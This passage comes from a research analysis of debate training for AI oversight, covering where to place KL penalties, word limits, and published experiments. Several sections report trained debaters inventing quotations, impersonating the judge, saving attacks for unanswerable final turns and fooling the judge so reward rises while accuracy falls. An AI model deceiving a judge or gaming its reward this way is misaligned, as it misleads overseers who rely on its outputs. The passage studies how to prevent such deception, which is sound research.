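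When checks are limited, their timing also matters. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector who must spread a fixed number of inspections over many periods. The inspector's best strategy depends only on how many periods and inspections remain. If the inspector can commit to a strategy in advance, the other player obeys the rules as long as any inspections are left. In a long debate, a debater no longer has to worry about being challenged once its opponent has used up all its challenges, so the opponent has good reason to save one for the end.

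### What debate theory requires of unchallenged claims

The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues covers only the debater's answer to the original question. It still holds if a debater supports a correct answer with a false subclaim that nobody examines. People who read the transcript's unchallenged statements as established facts would be relying on something the theory doesn't guarantee.

Dishonest moves are harder to catch when the opponent knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the flaw. Suppose the debate is about whether a large number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that it isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. A says that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains none. B has to pick one range to challenge, and A divides that range into ten again.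 After three rounds, the chance that B has reached a particular false claim is only about one in 1,000.

A KL penalty on A's individual subclaims would do little here, because A knowingly lies only in its first answer. Most of the subclaims are true, and A doesn't know which are false, so an honest but fallible reference might make the same claims.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that B doesn't have to guess where the flaw is. B gives a probability for every subclaim, and A chooses which one to pursue and states whether B's estimate is too high or too low. If neither can locate the flaw, B can spread the doubt over all the subclaims, and A can't find an estimate that is far wrong. B can do this without much more computation than A, provided each step has only a few subclaims.

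Payoffs in this scheme grow from round to round, so a fixed penalty strength restricts the debater much more in the first round than in the last. The growth factor ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. With ρ = 4 and five levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees an honest A an average payoff of only 1/4,096, while the payoff in the last round can be as high as 1. At α = 0.1, an advantage of 1/4,096 changes the reference's odds by about 0.25%, so the debater would give almost the same first answer as its reference, whether or not that answer is right.

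## What debate training has used to hold debaters in place

Only a few experiments have trained language models to debate, and they have mostly constrained the debaters by means other than a KL penalty. One study from 2024 penalized each speech for departing from a reference. The 2026 studies with published training details describe no KL penalty. They limit how much a debater can write and rely on the opponent to expose false claims.

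### A KL penalty on each speech

Anthropic's early work on debate training, reported in 2023, used reinforcement learning on single-turn debates and didn't clearly improve the judge's accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two-turn debates in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). One debater defended the right answer to a question about a short story, and the other defended a wrong one. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, could see the story only through the debaters' quotations.

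They used a variant of direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. For two speeches y₀ and y₁, training pushes the two sides of this equation together:

β·[log(π(y₀)/ρ(y₀)) − log(π(y₁)/ρ(y₁))] = γ·[r(y₀) − r(y₁)].

Here r is the judge's average final confidence in the speaker's answer, from 0 to 1, and the reference ρ is the same model after supervised training on earlier debates by people and GPT-4. If the equation held for every pair, the policy would be π(y) ∝ ρ(y)·exp(γ·r(y)/β), which is the single-decision solution with a whole speech as the move. With their settings of β = 0.5 and γ = 7, the penalty strength α is β/γ, or about 0.07. If one speech leaves the judge 10 percentage points more confident than another, its odds against the other are then about four times what they were under ρ. This calculation leaves out a small extra term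 in their objective, and the equation constrains only speeches like those in the training pairs.

To score the speeches, Arnesen and colleagues had the model write two versions of its first speech, then two versions of its second speech for each first speech. The score of a first speech is the judge's average confidence over the two debates that continue from it. They do not subtract the KL of the second speech from this score. The method therefore applies the whole-text rule to the tokens within a speech and the per-decision rule between speeches.

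This penalty was meant to prevent the text from degenerating. It could not have kept the debaters honest, because the reference had learned to defend whichever answer it was given. The trained model beat the reference in 82.5% of debates, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

Arnesen and colleagues also trained a "consultant", which argues for an assigned answer with no opponent, at a similar penalty strength of 0.05. The debater nearly doubled the number of words it quoted from the story. The consultant quoted about 70% less, although that estimate is noisy. In its second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated the first. Since the penalties were similar, the opponent better explains the difference.

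### Word limits and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues used stronger models and full reinforcement learning. Their debaters started from a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge voted eight times on each debate, and each debater's reward was its share of the votes.

Each training example updates only one turn. The program picks a turn at random and generates one response for each earlier turn to form a fixed prefix. It then generates several responses at the chosen turn, plays each of them out to the judge's verdict, and updates the model on those responses alone. Every turn gets an equal share of the training, and the model is trained on situations that its own current play leads to.

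Kenton and colleagues call their training method "a proprietary RL algorithm" and disclose no KL term in the main text or appendices. The algorithm may still have one, but two results suggest it was weak. When they prompted Alice to give wrong answers and hide the mistake, her accuracy started much lower than usual, but training raised it to about the same peak as in the ordinary runs. A strong penalty for departing from the starting policy under that prompt would have kept her answers wrong. They also prompted Bob to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, so training moved him away from his starting policy, which was the closest these experiments had to an honest reference.

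The disclosed restraints are simpler. Critiques and rebuttals had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and a debater who went over it lost reward in proportion to the excess. Neither Alice's solution nor anyone's private reasoning had a word limit. A badly formatted response could also lose the whole reward. For stability, the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate of the baseline, in which Alice writes solutions for the judge without an opponent.

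The word limits were essential. In preliminary runs without them, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues add in a separate post that Alice's accuracy collapsed in those runs.

With the limits in place, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% when the reward came from checking the true answer. The baseline soon began to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell. In the debate runs, this correlation stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

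The gain of two points at the peak is less certain than the stability. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison treats several answers to the same question as independent, which overstates the statistical confidence in the gain. Slower learning could explain some of the stability by delaying the point at which Alice learned to fool the judge, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. In matches against earlier and later versions of each other, Alice and Bob both seemed to have stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training, yet accuracy didn't collapse afterwards.

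### Which turns went wrong

Kenton and colleagues also read transcripts, partly with automated help. In some runs they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The table shows what they found late in training.

| Turn | Standard judge | Weakened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solution, no opponent | Nearly always impersonates the judge or Bob | Similar, with remarks that the judge is convinced |
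| Solution, with an opponent | Takes shortcuts and sometimes calls the problem flawed | Similar |
| Critique | Finds real gaps, but also quibbles over wording | Invents quotations and claims falsely that Alice misread the problem |
| Rebuttal | – | Uses capital letters and accuses Bob |

The opponent made Alice's first turn more honest, but the worst remaining falsehoods were in the critique. Kenton and colleagues accept this because they keep only Alice's first turn when they deploy the model. In their post, they compare Bob to a motivated defence attorney and say that he may lie as long as Alice's solutions improve. Relying on the whole transcript would require a stricter standard. The same network plays both roles, so a habit of bluffing as Bob might affect the model's behaviour elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues leave effects on deception to future work.

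They contrast their results with a concurrent study by Wells and co-authors, who trained debaters on easier mathematics problems. The debaters were Qwen models with 30 billion parameters, and the weaker of two judges was a Llama model with 8 billion. The study capped each piece of writing, including private reasoning, at 768 tokens. The training used a standard policy-gradient method, and its description gives no KL setting.

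Solution accuracy rose in that study, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it learned to say first that the solution appeared correct and then attack it in the final turn.

This delay resembles the late lies under the per-decision penalty in the previous section. A simpler explanation is that the proposer could not reply to the critic's final turn. An attack at that point has an advantage with or without a KL penalty, so the result doesn't help choose between the penalty rules. The study's main results also come from a single training run per setting.

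Rewards that follow the theory may not be enough to prevent such problems. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models in the prover–estimator format on long reading tasks, using rewards designed to match the theory's assumptions. They still describe the outcome as a failure of incentives.

### A word limit is not a KL penalty

A word limit restricts the length of a turn, but not its content or its likelihood under a reference policy. Bob can invent a quotation in ten words, so a 50-word limit doesn't reduce his reward for doing it. The limits worked for Kenton and colleagues because long critiques were an especially easy way to mislead their judge.

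A word limit can even move a debater away from its reference. Suppose the reference writes a critique of 100 words or fewer only one time in twenty. The closest policy that always obeys a 100-word limit has a KL divergence of log 20, or 3.0 nats, from the reference. A KL penalty used with a word limit would have to allow for this, for example by giving the reference the same limit in its prompt.

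A KL penalty can also discourage long critiques, but only those longer than the reference would write. If the reference ends its critique with probability 0.2 after each sentence, continuing for another 20 sentences adds 20 × log(1/0.8) = 4.5 nats. At α = 0.1, this subtracts 0.45 from a reward that ranges from 0 to 1. When a solution contains a subtle error and the reference would also write a long explanation, the same length adds almost nothing to the penalty. Kenton and colleagues regret that their word limits prevent Bob from explaining such errors fully. A KL penalty might avoid this problem, but nobody has reported trying it in place of the limits.

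### What a direct comparison would need

A direct test would train the same debaters once with the KL penalty in the reward and once with it in the loss, then compare where they make false claims. No published experiment appears to have done this. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) lists the studies by Arnesen, Wells, Kenton and their co-authors as the recent work on training with debate, and none of these compares the two placements.

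At least one debater would need two or more turns. If Alice writes a solution and Bob writes a critique, each speaks only once, so the two placements of the KL penalty can differ only in how they treat the tokens within a turn. If Alice also writes a rebuttal, her solution can lead to KL in the rebuttal.

The test also needs a judge whose decisions depend on the rebuttal. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debates without any training and found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge's performance. If that were true in training, lying in a rebuttal would earn almost no reward, and the two placements of the KL penalty would lead to nearly the same play. Kenton and colleagues found a benefit from rebuttals only with their weakened judge, so that judge would suit the test better.

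Three versions of the penalty would be worth training:

- KL in the reward, counting the rest of the current turn and the same debater's later turns.
- KL in the reward, counting the current turn only.
- KL in the loss, with an estimator that has the usual direction of KL.

The second version is close to what Arnesen and colleagues used. Someone using the training method of Kenton and colleagues could also easily implement it by mistake, because the program updates only one turn at a time and might apply the KL penalty only to the text it is updating. Including this version would separate the effect of later tokens from the effect of later turns. All the runs should use the same word limits, learning rates and judge.

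### Why the total KL has to match

Comparing a penalty in the reward with one in the loss at the same strength would be misleading, because they allow different amounts of KL. The small debate from the first section shows how much this matters. In the last row of the table, the penalty in the reward is weaker, so that its total KL equals that of the penalty in the loss.

| Placement of the KL | α | Total KL per debate | False openings | False defences if challenged | Debates with a defended falsehood |
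|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1 | 0.076 | 4.3% | 60% | 1.3% |
| Reward | 1 | 0.018 | 1.6% | 60% | 0.47% |
| Reward | 0.73 | 0.076 | 3.2% | 91% | 1.4% |

KL in the reward looks much safer when the versions are compared at equal penalty strength, but at the same total KL it gives fewer false openings and slightly more defended falsehoods, because A defends its lies more often. In general, a debater trained to the optimum with KL in the reward earns the highest payoff possible for its total KL. If the judge rewards successful lies, a higher payoff can come from more of them. A fair test would therefore train each version at several penalty strengths and compare runs with the same total KL.

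Researchers would then count the false claims in each turn. Invented quotations are the easiest to count, since a program can search the opponent's text for the quoted words. Mathematical steps would need a checker or a stronger model. Researchers would need to divide each count by the number of times play reached that turn, because otherwise a rarely reached turn would appear to have few false claims whatever the debater does there.

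In the small debate, about 30 challenged lies from each version would usually distinguish a defence rate of 91% from one of 60%. Collecting them from ordinary play would take about 2,000 debates, because fewer than 2% of debates contain a challenged false opening under the matched penalty in the reward. Researchers could get the same information from 30 debates by writing the false opening and the challenge themselves. They would still need to repeat the training several times, since two runs with identical settings can produce different results.

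### A cheaper version without training

The research group Arcadia Alignment has developed a way to imitate debate training that could serve as a first test. For each question, the group samples 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a judge scores every resulting debate. The group then imitates training by choosing the best of N samples at a turn, with a separate N for each player. On coding problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered their accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Also choosing the best critiques made almost no difference.

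Choosing the best of N responses also limits the divergence from the untrained model to log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 nats for N = 10. It can make a response at most N times as likely. With N = 10, a bluff that the untrained critic tries once in a thousand critiques would stay below 1%, while reinforcement learning could make it routine. The small effect of improving the critic this way is therefore compatible with the bluffing that appeared in trained critics.

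Researchers could use the same samples to compare the penalty rules by weighting each sample by exp(score/α) instead of choosing the best of N. This weighting gives the penalized policy with the untrained model as the reference. Suppose Alice has an honest solution that the judge accepts with confidence 0.7 whatever rebuttal follows. She also has a flawed solution with 20 possible rebuttals, of which 19 leave the judge's confidence at 0.3 and one, a bluff, raises it to 0.9. With α = 0.1 and the critique held fixed, Alice chooses the bluff 96% of the time after giving the flawed solution, under both the per-decision and whole-play rules.

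The per-decision rule values the flawed solution at the average confidence, 0.87. The whole-play rule subtracts the penalty for 2.7 nats of KL in the rebuttal, leaving 0.61. As a result, the per-decision rule multiplies Alice's odds of choosing the flawed solution over the honest one by 5.6, and the whole-play rule multiplies them by 0.39.

Sampling one question this way costs about $500 in calls to the debating model, far less than a training run with a frontier model. The main limitation is that 20 rebuttals will rarely include a lie the untrained model tells only once in a thousand attempts, so studying the rarest lies would still require training.
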